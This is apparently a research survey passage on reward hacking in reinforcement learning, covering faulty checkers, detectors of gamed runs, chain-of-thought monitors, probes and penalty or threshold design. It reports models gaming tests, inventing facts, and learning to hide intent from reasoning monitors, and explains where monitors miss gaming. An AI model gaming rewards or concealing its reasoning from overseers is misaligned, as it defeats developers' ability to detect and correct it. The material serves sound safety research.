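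Suppose a checker gives the same verdicts in two worlds, but every response it accepts is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the verdicts, so from the same starting point it produces the same record in both worlds, apart from chance. A monitor that uses only this record will raise an alarm equally often in both. Its detection rate in the second world therefore equals its false-alarm rate in the first, so its J is zero. More data doesn't help, as with the overlapping neighbourhoods in robust testing.

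Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong isn't enough to identify them. For any accepted response, one can construct two worlds with the same record, one in which the response is correct and one in which it is wrong. So in at least one of these worlds, the monitor mislabels the response at least half the time.

The third proof concerns attempts to reduce accepted errors without reducing correct responses. It divides the accepted responses into two sets, A and B, and considers two possible worlds. A is correct and B is wrong in the first world, and the reverse is true in the second. The record is the same in both, so any correction based on it must also be the same. A correction that makes B less common reduces errors in the first world but reduces correct responses in the second. Penalizing large changes to the model doesn't solve this problem, because the penalty contains no information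 about correctness either.

These proofs allow for every assignment of correctness that fits the verdicts, but a person usually knows more than the verdicts. A programmer who knows what an accepted program is for can read it and see that it fails on an empty list. Detection is therefore still possible, but the proofs show that it requires some information about correctness from outside the checker. Moya and colleagues get this information by auditing some of the accepted responses.

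The results depend only partly on the assumption of no false alarms. With false alarms, the growth condition still holds among accepted responses. But fewer accepted errors no longer guarantee more correct answers overall, because correct answers that the checker rejects may also become rarer.

### Training against checkers with known faults

Measuring how far reward and truth drift apart requires knowing the truth for every response. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can calculate it. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's actions. The model is given one of these decisions and must explain it by naming the features responsible, such as the user's role or the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so the program can work out exactly which features mattered. A response's true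 score is higher when it names the relevant features and leaves out the irrelevant ones.

They trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each checker, one exact and several faulty, and also scored every response with the exact checker. The true score on held-out cases was 0.731 before this training. The table gives one run for each checker.

| Checker used in training | Reward at the end of training | True score on held-out cases |
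|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| One rule missing | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Random errors, 5% per feature | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Random errors, 15% per feature | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| Random errors, 30% per feature | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features (recall) | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features (sufficiency) | 1.000 | 0.667 |

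The last checker tests whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. On held-out cases, it gave the trained model an average score of 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Over the run, the average number of features that the model named rose from 6.0 to 7.5.

Four checkers ended with the same reward, 1.000, although the true scores ranged from 0.667 to 0.865. The number of features named in the responses rose beyond its initial range only under the two checkers that ignored irrelevant features. That rise is a useful clue only to someone who already knows that irrelevant features are a fault.

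Checking only the decision failed for another reason. The model nearly always stated the decision correctly, so all responses in a group earned the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

With random errors at rates of 15% and 30% per feature, the true score ended below where it started, which doesn't fit the claim that noise only slows learning. But the experiment differs from Rad and colleagues' model, because its reward is a graded score and a 15% error rate on each of ten features distorts about 80% of the explanations. The distortion may also favour some kinds of explanation over others, so it may not be purely random. Random and exploitable errors did about equal harm in this experiment, but under random errors the reward was low enough for the developer to see that something was wrong.

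The checker with a missing rule gave low rewards but did no harm, because it still ranked explanations in almost the right order and training depends on comparisons within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured, before any training, how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. The rate was 50% for the checker that looked only at the decision, 21% for the sufficiency checker and 14% for the checker with 15% random errors.

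In the first set of runs, the amount of misranking predicted the damage fairly well after adjusting for how many training steps carried any signal. For the same amount of misranking, checkers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low.

Results from a second software implementation support the direction of the effect more strongly than its size. Compared with the exact checker, the sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, far below the original 0.218, and Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The damage ratio was 3.2 this time, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

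### Why leaky tests did little harm in one study

The faults in those checkers were deliberate, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Two copies of the same model trained on 250 problems. One was rewarded using the original tests and the other using a set of about 100 extra tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and the main comparisons were fixed in advance.

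The original tests rewarded many programs that failed the extra tests. On problems that an audit had marked as leaky before training, such programs made up 45.9% of rewarded responses, compared with 2.1% on the others. Reward during training was 8.4 points higher with the original tests. Yet on held-out problems the two copies finished only 0.2 points apart, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7. In two other model families, accepted errors were also concentrated on leaky problems.

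Accepted errors also didn't become much more common during training. They made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, and their share didn't grow in a run twice as long. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. The study concludes that the weak tests selected errors the models already made and didn't teach them new ones.

This is consistent with Moya and colleagues, who claim only that accepted errors grow under a certain condition. Training did have opportunities to reinforce wrong code. In 12% to 14% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so only programs that failed those tests received positive feedback. But the bugs varied. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different, so no single wrong program accumulated the reward.

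The small average difference may also hide some damage. On held-out problems marked as leaky, the copy trained with the original tests ended 1.6 points behind. This comparison was unplanned, a few problems account for most of the gap, and the gap didn't replicate clearly in the other models. The study covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison and got the opposite result. The task was to infer a general rule from labelled examples. One checker tested only whether an answer gave the right labels for those examples, so an answer could pass without stating any rule. The other repeated the test after renaming the objects, so that only a general rule would pass.

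Gupta and Joshi trained two identical models, one with each checker. With the first checker, the gap between the reward and the score on the stricter test began to grow midway through training, at about step 250 by their estimate, and kept growing, while with the second it stayed near zero.

The results probably differ because one kind of invalid answer satisfied Helff and colleagues' weaker checker on every problem, so a model that learned it once could use it everywhere. In MBPP, a missing test lets a particular bug pass in a particular program, and learning that bug helps little on the next problem. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

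### The model's ability to find the errors

A checker's faults matter only if the model can produce the responses that trigger them. In Arunkumar and colleagues' replication, the sufficiency checker did not clearly harm a weakly prepared version of Phi-3.5-mini, which started with a true score of 0.672. A version with more preparation started at 0.764, and the same checker lowered its final score by 0.087 compared with exact training.

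Helff and colleagues found a similar pattern in released models. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini gave no answers that passed the weaker check but failed the stricter one. It gave 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Across all the models they tested, 458 of 498 such answers came from the harder half of the problems.

None of the tested models trained without RLVR gave such answers. This comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment because the released models differ in many other ways. All the evidence comes from one benchmark.

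A checker can also make more errors on answers from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that accepted 32% of wrong answers from weaker models but 83% from stronger ones. These rates were not measured during training, and their survey found no study that directly measured how often a model in training comes to trigger a checker's exploitable errors. Evidence on differences between model families is also limited, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

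## How well do detectors of reward gaming hold up before and after training against them?

Most published detection rates come from scoring fixed collections of gamed and honest runs, so the scores have no effect on the runs. Detectors often do well under these conditions. When a model is trained against a detector, it changes in response to the scores, and a rate measured beforehand is a poor guide to how much gaming the detector will miss.

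### Detection with and without the agent's reasoning

Bercovich and colleagues collected 3,632 gamed runs and 2,352 legitimate ones from AI agents working at a computer's command line. They got the gamed runs by telling the agents to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task. A judge model, GPT-5.4, then gave every run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It also scored two altered copies of each gamed run. In one, the researchers had rewritten the agent's reasoning so that it never mentioned gaming. The other contained only the agent's commands and the computer's output.

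| What the judge saw of the gamed runs | AUC | Detection at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 0.97 | 82% |
| Rewritten reasoning | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and output only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUC barely changes, so on its own it would hide the fact that the detection rate falls by almost half.

The 44% is less certain than it looks. The honest runs have the same average score, 0.18, in all three comparisons, so the judge apparently always scored them with their commentary included. Removing the commentary might change their scores too, which would move the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate.

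Rewriting the reasoning lowered the AUC most for kinds of gaming that resemble legitimate work. With the commentary removed, the AUC was 0.95 for runs by GPT-5.4 but 0.88 for runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a single threshold for all agents would miss more gaming by some than by others.

### How many alarms are correct?

Gamed runs outnumber honest ones in this collection, but they are usually a minority in ordinary use. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 38 research tasks without asking them to game anything. The models gamed 2.9% of runs on tasks with a specific product, such as a faster program, and 30.5% of those on open-ended tasks that covered more of the research process.

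Suppose a checker examines 1,000 runs, of which 29 are gamed and 971 are honest. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it flags about 49 honest runs. If it detects 82% of the gamed runs, it flags 24 of them, and about 33% of its alarms are correct. If it detects 44%, it flags 13, and about 21% of its alarms are correct.

| Share of runs that are gamed | Correct alarms with full reasoning | Correct alarms with actions only |
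|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 33% | 21% |
| 30.5% | 88% | 79% |

This arithmetic is only an illustration, because it combines detection rates from one set of tasks with gaming rates from another, but it shows why operators want higher thresholds. At the lower gaming rate, two out of three alarms concern honest work with full reasoning, and four out of five without it. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 2.5% with full reasoning or 1.3% without it. In practice it would have to fall further, because a higher threshold would also catch less gaming.

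As gaming becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of a checker's flags. If a checker deters most gaming, most of its flags will be false alarms, and its operators may then raise the threshold that made it effective.

### A rerun that tolerates a gap of 0.15

In another part of the study, Huang and colleagues allowed the agents to game the scoring, then audited each submission by rerunning it with the original scoring program on data the agent never had. The audit raises an alarm if the agent changed a protected file, if the submission behaves incorrectly on the new data, or if the reported score exceeds the rerun's by more than 0.15 (for some metrics, by more than 15% of the rerun's score). Of 505 confirmed cases of gaming, 38 passed the audit.

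A tolerance of 0.15 (15 percentage points of accuracy) is wide, but narrowing it would have helped little. The median gap among the 38 cases that passed was 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.01 would still have missed about half of them. It would also have flagged many honest agents, since chance alone often produces a larger gap. Among the cases that the audit caught, the median gap was only 0.08, so in at least half of them the absolute gap was below 0.15 and the audit caught the gaming through either the relative limit or one of the other two checks.

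A rerun detects only gains that disappear on new data. Suppose an honest method would reach 70% accuracy, and an agent uses forbidden information to reach 80%. If the information concerns only the particular items in the visible data, the rerun gives 70% and the residual is 10 points. If it reveals a pattern that also holds in the new data, the rerun gives 80% and the residual is zero. The program does predict better in the second case, but the agent didn't get the improvement in the way the task required. Because the gain appears in both scores, it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and no threshold on the difference can detect it. Detecting this kind of gaming requires evidence about how the agent obtained its result.

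### Training against a judge that reads the reasoning

Detection works best when a judge can read the agent's reasoning, so developers might want to penalize whatever such a judge flags. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) tested this. According to the summary in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), a judge that read the reasoning caught far more gaming in coding tasks than one that saw only actions, but training against the judge taught models to hide their intent. The penalty can also fail to stop the gaming. Training can therefore change real reasoning in roughly the same way Bercovich and colleagues did when they rewrote it by hand, and an operator who sees fewer alarms can't tell whether the model is gaming less or mentioning it less.

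Later work found that reasoning can become uninformative even when nobody penalizes it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three language models on rewards that contradicted their instructions. For example, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. By the end of training, the models gamed the reward in 87% of their answers on average. A judge that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the gamed answers, because the models mostly kept discussing the task as the prompt described it. Few real rewards contradict the instructions so directly, but leaving the word limit out of the prompt didn't make the gaming easier to detect on average.

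Yan and Hewitt then had another language model study the training records and describe what the reward favoured. They repeated the training with this description in half of the prompts. The judge now flagged 85% of gamed answers, but it also flagged more answers from models trained on the correct reward. The models still gamed 79% of their answers, so the method mainly made gaming easier to detect.

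The loss of information doesn't affect every model equally. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) examined two models at several stages of training on rewards that encouraged gaming. It tested whether a judge noticed when a model switched to a different software library, which is related to gaming but isn't gaming itself. For OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, detection fell from 75% before training to 25% after 1,200 steps. For GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, it rose from 88% to 94% over 350 steps. The models differ in too many ways, including the length of training, to attribute the opposite results to size.

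Teaching a model not to game doesn't necessarily make gaming easier to detect either. Khursheed and colleagues trained a model to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, and then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded gaming. The model still learned to game, and monitors caught a smaller share of its gamed work than of the gamed work of a model that had never learned the rules.

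### Three tasks with known loopholes

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on three tasks, each with a known way to game the reward. They switched off the model's reasoning, so their checkers could use only its answers or its internal states.

| Task | Intended work | Reward gaming |
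|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve programming problems | Interfering with the tests |
| Medical chat | Give advice that agrees with a physician's | Agreeing with the patient's wrong guess |
| Biography | Write an accurate, detailed paragraph | Inventing facts |

The study included 670 runs, ten of each design with different random seeds. Most experiments used the coding task. A coding run counted as gamed if gamed answers came to outnumber correct ones, or if correct answers fell below half the untrained model's rate. Without a checker, all ten runs on the standard problems ended in gaming.

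One checker was a probe trained on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. The other was a judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, which had a description of the evaluation but not of the loophole. Wong and colleagues aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate with each, and also tried other thresholds for the probe. Separate test data gave these rates for coding:

| Checker | Intended false-alarm rate | Measured false-alarm rate | Detection rate | J |
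|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 0.12 |
| Probe | 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 0.41 |
| Probe | 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.48 |
| Judge | 5% | 3.5% | 67% | 0.64 |

The threshold intended to flag 10% of honest answers flagged four times as many. The judge gives whole-number scores, so its threshold can't be set to flag exactly 5% of honest answers.

During training, the penalty for an alarm was as large as the reward for a correct solution, but most runs still ended in gaming. Models trained against the judge finished only slightly more accurate than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe finished slightly less accurate than it.

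Wong and colleagues tested whether each of 70 features of the gamed answers was linked to the judge's misses. They found a statistically significant link for 37, compared with the three or four expected by chance. The links were individually weak, but some of the features linked to misses became much more common in training. One appeared in 5% of gamed answers without a checker and in 29% with the judge.

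### Accuracy before training predicted little

GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B judged stored coding answers with almost equal accuracy (85.2% and 85.7%), but models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. Across four judges, the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training, although Wong and colleagues say more judges are needed to confirm this. Reasoning before giving a verdict made Qwen3-235B more accurate at the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

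A second judge is also only partly independent of the first. In three of the runs trained against Qwen3-235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, accuracy fell by 30% to 34% for three other judges from different developers, none of which had been used in the training. The estimates are rough, with intervals from about 12% to 51%, but all show a clear loss. A majority vote among these judges would probably have repeated many of the same misses.

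Wong and colleagues compared the real checkers with simulated ones, which they made by randomly flipping some of the true labels. A model can't learn to exploit random errors. A simulated checker that was right 70% of the time has a J of only 0.4, yet it matched or outperformed the probe and the judge, both in suppressing gaming and in the model's final accuracy. The judge had started with an accuracy of 86% and a J of 0.64. Nobody can build such a simulated checker without knowing the right labels, so it serves only as a benchmark. The result suggests that a developer choosing between two judges should prefer the less accurate one if its errors are harder to predict.

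### A probe can wear out while the run looks clean

When a probe misses a gamed answer, either it would have missed that answer before training or training has changed the model's internal states. To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues ran the same text through the trained and untrained models and compared the probe's scores, calling the difference representation drift. In runs with a probe penalty, the gamed answers that spread first were ones the probe would have missed before training, and drift appeared later, once gaming was common. A developer who examined only the final model would see the drift and might wrongly blame it for the first failures.

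A better probe suppressed the gaming but didn't always prevent the drift. Wong and colleagues trained one on gamed answers from three runs without a checker, and it detected 92% of gaming in test data. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe, no gaming broke out and the probe's scores didn't drift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe suppressed gaming, but its scores drifted down by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the original probe. These runs also used somewhat easier problems, which reduce gaming on their own.

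In one run with a low-threshold probe, the model never gamed its reward, yet the probe flagged about 60% of its answers early in training. By step 400 these false alarms had almost disappeared, but the probe had also become worse at detecting gaming. When Wong and colleagues tested it on stored examples of gaming, its detection rate had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the model had discovered the loophole later, the probe would have missed about half of the gamed answers. Developers can't detect this decline from the alarm rate alone, but they can check for it by regularly passing stored examples through the current model and scoring them again.

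### How hard should the checker push?

Wong and colleagues varied the threshold, the size of the penalty and whether the penalty grew with the checker's score. They measured the pressure on the model as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before gaming appeared.

More pressure reduced gaming (correlation −0.65), but small penalties and high thresholds didn't reduce it at all. At the threshold that detected only 13% of gaming, most gamed answers escaped the penalty, so the model could keep gaming without evading the probe.

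But pressure also correlated with more drift, though more weakly (0.24 in absolute value). In the strongest setting, where the penalty grew with the score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, four runs in ten collapsed into worthless answers that the detector did not flag. In one of these runs, nearly all the answers flagged before the collapse had been honest. The average penalty early in training was close to the full reward for a correct solution, which left little incentive to solve the problems.

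False alarms do more harm in training than in an ordinary inspection, where they waste an investigator's time. Penalizing honest work teaches the model to avoid whatever made that work look suspicious, even if that means it stops doing the work.

### Screening instead of penalizing

A developer can also leave flagged answers out of training without penalizing them, which Wong and colleagues call screening. Screening with probes eliminated the drift. A penalty rewards the model for lowering the probe's score, because training compares flagged answers with unflagged ones. Screening removes the flagged answers from that comparison, which probably explains the difference.

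Screening didn't stop gaming that exploited the probe's existing errors, and it didn't help with judges. It also leaves the model fewer answers to learn from, because every false alarm removes an honest answer.

When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen out every answer that met their definition of gaming, gaming still emerged in four of ten runs. The definition covered only answers that interfered with the tests and failed to solve the problem. Failed attempts to interfere, and answers that interfered but also contained a correct solution, stayed in training, and nothing taught the model that interfering was wrong. By its own definition, the checker had no false alarms and no misses, so its J was 1, but that definition was too narrow to prevent the habit. A lower threshold can compensate by removing similar behaviour along with the gaming.

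### Easier problems

Problem difficulty also affected gaming. The untrained model scored 20% on the standard set and 49% on an easier set of the same size that Wong and colleagues built. Without any checker, 60% of runs on the easier problems ended in gaming, compared with 100% on the standard ones.

The difference between six runs in ten and ten in ten is weak evidence on its own, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if difficulty made no difference. But the runs with probes and judges showed the same trend, and gaming appeared about 70 steps later on the easier problems. Wong and colleagues also doubled the length of the runs on the easier set and found almost no change, so the original runs hadn't simply ended before the gaming could appear.

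Their explanation is that a model that often solves the problem receives plenty of reward for honest solutions before it finds the loophole. On hard problems, a gamed answer may be the only one in its group that receives any reward. Models trained on the easier set also scored about 4 points higher on the common test, even when they had learned to game the reward.

### What the improved designs achieved and cost

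Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. For the probes, they switched from penalties to screening. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to training without a checker.

| Task and checker | Change in gaming rate |
|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | −22.4 |
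| Medical chat, judge | −23.2 |
| Biography, probe | −9 |
| Biography, judge | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both designs reduced gaming to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The judge did this without lowering performance, while the probe lowered it by 1.2 points. The original probe had not reduced gaming.

With a threshold set for 10% false alarms, the probe detected only 18% of gaming in test data. Lowering the threshold raised detection to 75%, but the probe then also flagged 48% of honest answers, too many for an inspector to investigate. That rate is tolerable in screening because a false alarm removes one training example without reducing the model's reward, and the developer can generate more examples.

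The biography judge stopped nearly all the gaming but didn't fully restore accuracy. Before training, evidence supported 23% of the model's factual claims. Training without the loophole raised this to 49%, and training with the loophole and no checker lowered it to 11%. With the improved judge, the figure was 32%. Most of the improvement over the first design came from the lower threshold and the more capable judge.

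The biography probe remained weak because the gaming that emerged in training differed from the examples the probe was trained on. It detected 68% of the false statements in its own data but only about 30% of the gamed biographies that appeared as gaming spread. Screening and easier problems made its results slightly worse.

These results come from one small model that answered without reasoning. A larger model may find subtler ways to game, and the effects of difficulty or screening may differ. Wong and colleagues also knew every loophole in advance, so they could label each answer and measure every error. In real training, a developer may face several kinds of gaming at once and have no label for any of them.

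That knowledge also helped them set the thresholds. For the judges, and for the probes in medical chat and biography, they used stored examples of the same gaming the checker would have to detect. They suggest that a developer could instead measure false alarms during the first 15 to 20 steps of training, before gaming spreads, but they didn't test this.

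## How should the error budget be set when the checked party optimizes against it?

The usual way to set an error budget is to fix a false-alarm rate, say 1%, and choose the test that misses a given falsification least often. In the score example, with noise of 1 point and no mismatch, this gives a threshold of 2.33 points. A designer who expects inflations of 5 points calculates a miss rate of 0.4% and may accept it. But the agent decides how much to inflate after the designer has set the threshold. If an alarm cancels the agent's gain but brings no further penalty, the agent does best by adding 1.9 points, which the checker misses two times out of three, for an average gain of 1.27 points per report.

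Assuming the wrong alternative can also lead the designer to choose the wrong test. The nuclear inspectors' test for changes between balances caught almost every sudden loss of 50 kg but only 5% of steady ones, so a diverter who knew the test would take the material steadily. A designer facing an optimizing party should therefore choose the threshold by working out that party's best response to each possible one.

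### Limiting the worst undetected gain

One approach is to add the harm from false alarms to the most an agent can gain on average, counting a flagged report as no gain. Suppose a false alarm does as much harm as 20 points of undetected inflation, and half of all reports are gamed.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Agent's best inflation | Average gain | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.1 | 0.51 | 3.68 |
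| 2 | 2.3% | 1.7 | 1.05 | 1.51 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 1.9 | 1.27 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.3 | 1.74 | 1.77 |

With a 20-point penalty for a false alarm, the best threshold is about 2.2, which is close to the conventional one only because of that assumed penalty. If the penalty is 5 points, the best threshold is 1.6, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. If the penalty is 20 points but only one report in ten is gamed, the best threshold is about 3.

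Mismatch raises the total loss at every threshold. Suppose the honest mismatch can be up to 2 points in either direction, and the designer assumes the worst for both honest and gaming agents. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 20 points, the best threshold is 4.1 and the total loss is 4.7 points, of which 4.3 come from undetected gain.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other sees it and responds. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use such a game to set thresholds for a simulated chemical plant with five safety-critical sensors. Their software predicts each critical reading from other measurements and control signals, and each sensor has its own threshold. They limit how far total false alarms can exceed those of a conventional design, rather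 than assigning a penalty to each false alarm. Within that fixed limit, they minimize the damage an undetected falsification can do at the worst-affected sensor.

Their algorithm starts from the conventional thresholds and estimates the worst undetected falsification for each sensor. It lowers the threshold of the sensor where that falsification does the most damage and counts the extra false alarms. To offset them, it raises the threshold of the sensor where the worst falsification does the least damage. It then repeats the procedure from the new thresholds, halving the step size whenever a change makes the worst case worse.

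The conventional design was meant to average one hour between false alarms. The algorithm allowed more false alarms for the liquid level in one vessel, which was the most vulnerable reading, and fewer for the reactor's temperature, which was the least vulnerable. Ghafouri and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the worst impact without increasing the total number of false alarms.

The benefit of setting unequal thresholds depends on how much the value of inflation differs between tasks. Suppose a checker handles two kinds of task, and a point of inflation is worth five times as much on one as on the other. With a threshold of 2.33 for both, the agent's best average gain is worth 6.3 on the valuable tasks and 1.3 on the others. Moving almost the whole false-alarm allowance to the valuable tasks lowers their threshold to 2.06 and raises the other to 3.7. The gains become 5.4 and 2.3,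 so the worst-case gain falls by only 14%.

The algorithm also relies on estimates of the worst falsification, which may be too low. Finding the exact answer is computationally hard, and the algorithm may stop at thresholds that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Ghafouri and colleagues tested it only with linear prediction models. Their neural networks predicted sensor readings more accurately but often allowed considerably larger undetected falsifications, so a designer can't assume that the model with the smallest average error allows the smallest undetected falsifications.

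### Making gaming unprofitable

A developer who trains a model can also penalize it for an alarm. Let *R* be the reward for passing the tests, *P* the penalty for an alarm, and *s* the solve rate, which is the share of honest attempts that pass. The checker flags gamed answers at a rate *d* and honest ones at a rate *a*. If a gamed answer always passes the tests, the average rewards are:

gamed answer: *R* − *dP*

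honest attempt: *sR* − *aP*

Since J is *d* − *a*, gaming earns less than honest work when

*P* × J > *R*(1 − *s*)

The right-hand side is how much more reward gaming would earn than honest work if there were no checker. A small reward for code that compiles raises both averages equally, so it cancels out.

Wong and colleagues compare the two averages for one case but don't state this general condition, which follows from the assumptions above. In their coding task, a correct solution earned 3.0, code that compiled earned 0.5, and the standard penalty was also 3.0. The model solved about 35% of problems honestly when gaming usually spread. With a simulated checker that was right 90% of the time, a gamed answer earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earned 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

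These figures match the paper's, although its explanation mentions penalties only for correct attempts that the checker flags. If the checker penalized only those, honest attempts would earn about 1.4. The figure of 1.25 requires penalties on 10% of all honest attempts, including failed ones.

When the penalty equals the pass reward, J must exceed 1 − *s*, so harder tasks need better checkers.

| Solve rate | J needed if *P* = *R* | Penalty needed if J = 0.8 | Penalty needed if J = 0.4 |
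|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.25*R* | 2.5*R* |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.0*R* | 2.0*R* |
| 35% | 0.65 | 0.81*R* | 1.6*R* |
| 49% | 0.51 | 0.64*R* | 1.3*R* |

The solve rates of 20% and 49% are the untrained model's scores on the standard and easier coding problems.

Training compares answers to the same problem, so the condition has to hold for each problem separately, and an average solve rate can't show whether it holds for the hardest ones. If the model never solves a problem, *P* × J must exceed *R*, which is impossible with an imperfect checker when the penalty equals the pass reward. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier study of the same coding task, reached a similar conclusion from a run in which gaming spread even though the checker penalized most gamed answers. It advises making the penalty large enough that gaming earns less on average than the small reward most incorrect answers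 get for their format.

The condition changes if gaming earns less than an honest success. In the medical chat task, a correct answer earned 1.0, and an answer that agreed with the patient's wrong guess earned 0.5. If the model's honest answers are right more than half the time, agreeing with a wrong guess earns less on average than answering honestly, even without a penalty. The untrained model was right 25% of the time on the standard questions and 56% on the easier ones, which may help explain why easier questions reduced gaming.

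A developer can also cancel the reward of a flagged answer instead of subtracting a penalty. A gamed answer earns (1 − *d*)*R* on average, the same as with a penalty equal to the pass reward. But an honest attempt earns *s*(1 − *a*)*R*, because a failed attempt earns nothing whether or not it is flagged. Gaming is unprofitable when the miss rate, 1 − *d*, is below *s*(1 − *a*), which is slightly less than the solve rate. With a solve rate of 35% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the checker must catch 69% of gamed answers, compared with 75% when flagged failed attempts are also penalized.

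### Does the condition predict what happened in training?

With a solve rate of 35% and the standard penalty, gaming should spread whenever J is below 0.65. The results only partly fit this prediction.

| Checker | J before training | Does gaming pay? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.80 | No | Gaming in one of three early runs |
| Judge | 0.64 | Slightly | Gaming in most runs |
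| Simulated, 70% accurate | 0.40 | Yes | Apparently little gaming in three early runs |
| Probe | 0.41 | Yes | Gaming in most runs |

The prediction fails most clearly for the 70% checker, with which gaming should earn 1.4 on average and an honest attempt only 0.65. Yet in *Steering RL Training*, only one run with a penalty, at any level of checker accuracy, ended with gaming in more than 20% of answers, and that run apparently used the 90% checker. In the later experiments, which had ten runs per design, the 70% checker also did at least as well as the real probe and judge.

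Three runs of 200 steps are too few to be conclusive, but the condition may also overstate how much gaming raises expected reward at first, because it assumes that every attempt at gaming passes the tests. If some attempts fail, and the simulated checker treats the failures as honest work, gaming raises expected reward against the 70% checker only when more than 58% of attempts succeed. A model whose first attempts usually fail would therefore learn to avoid gaming. Neither study tested this explanation.

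A model in training doesn't compare rewards as a rational player would, because training can reinforce only the answers that the model happens to produce. The untrained model gamed or tried to game the coding task in 0.09% of its answers, about one answer every four or five training steps. Without a checker, gaming is always advantageous, but four of the ten runs on easier problems still finished without gaming becoming dominant. The condition is therefore a better guide to the direction in which training pushes the model once gaming appears regularly than to whether or when gaming will appear.

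Unlike a rational player, a model may also fail to look for the best available answer. In the biography task, the model learned to invent facts even though, as Wong and colleagues point out, accurate and detailed paragraphs would have earned more. Using the actual solve rate partly allows for this, because it measures what the model can do rather than what would be best.

Using the average J can also set the penalty too low. A checker may catch 90% of one kind of gaming and 20% of another. Training makes the second kind more common, so the designer should use the lowest detection rate to calculate J in the condition. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5% and the two kinds are equally common before training. The average J is 0.50, but J for the second kind is only 0.15. With a solve rate of 35%, deterring the second kind takes a penalty of 4.3 times the pass reward, while the average J gives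 a penalty of only 1.3 times. The simulated checkers did not have this problem because their errors were random.

### Setting the level from the stakes

Drug regulators deal with companies that may know their drug doesn't work. A company pays for a clinical trial, and the regulator approves the drug if the result passes a statistical test. The test's significance level is the chance that an ineffective drug passes, so here it is a miss rate, not a false-alarm rate.

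*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million, and 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones pass the test and are approved. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it has no reason to run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. Lowering the significance level to 0.5% makes trials of ineffective drugs unprofitable again.

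For a trial that costs *C* and an approval worth *R*, bluffing doesn't pay if

significance level ≤ *C*/*R*

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) showed that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by setting the significance level equal to this ratio. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) estimated the ratio at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large final trial before approval. A 15% significance level is much looser than the conventional 5%.

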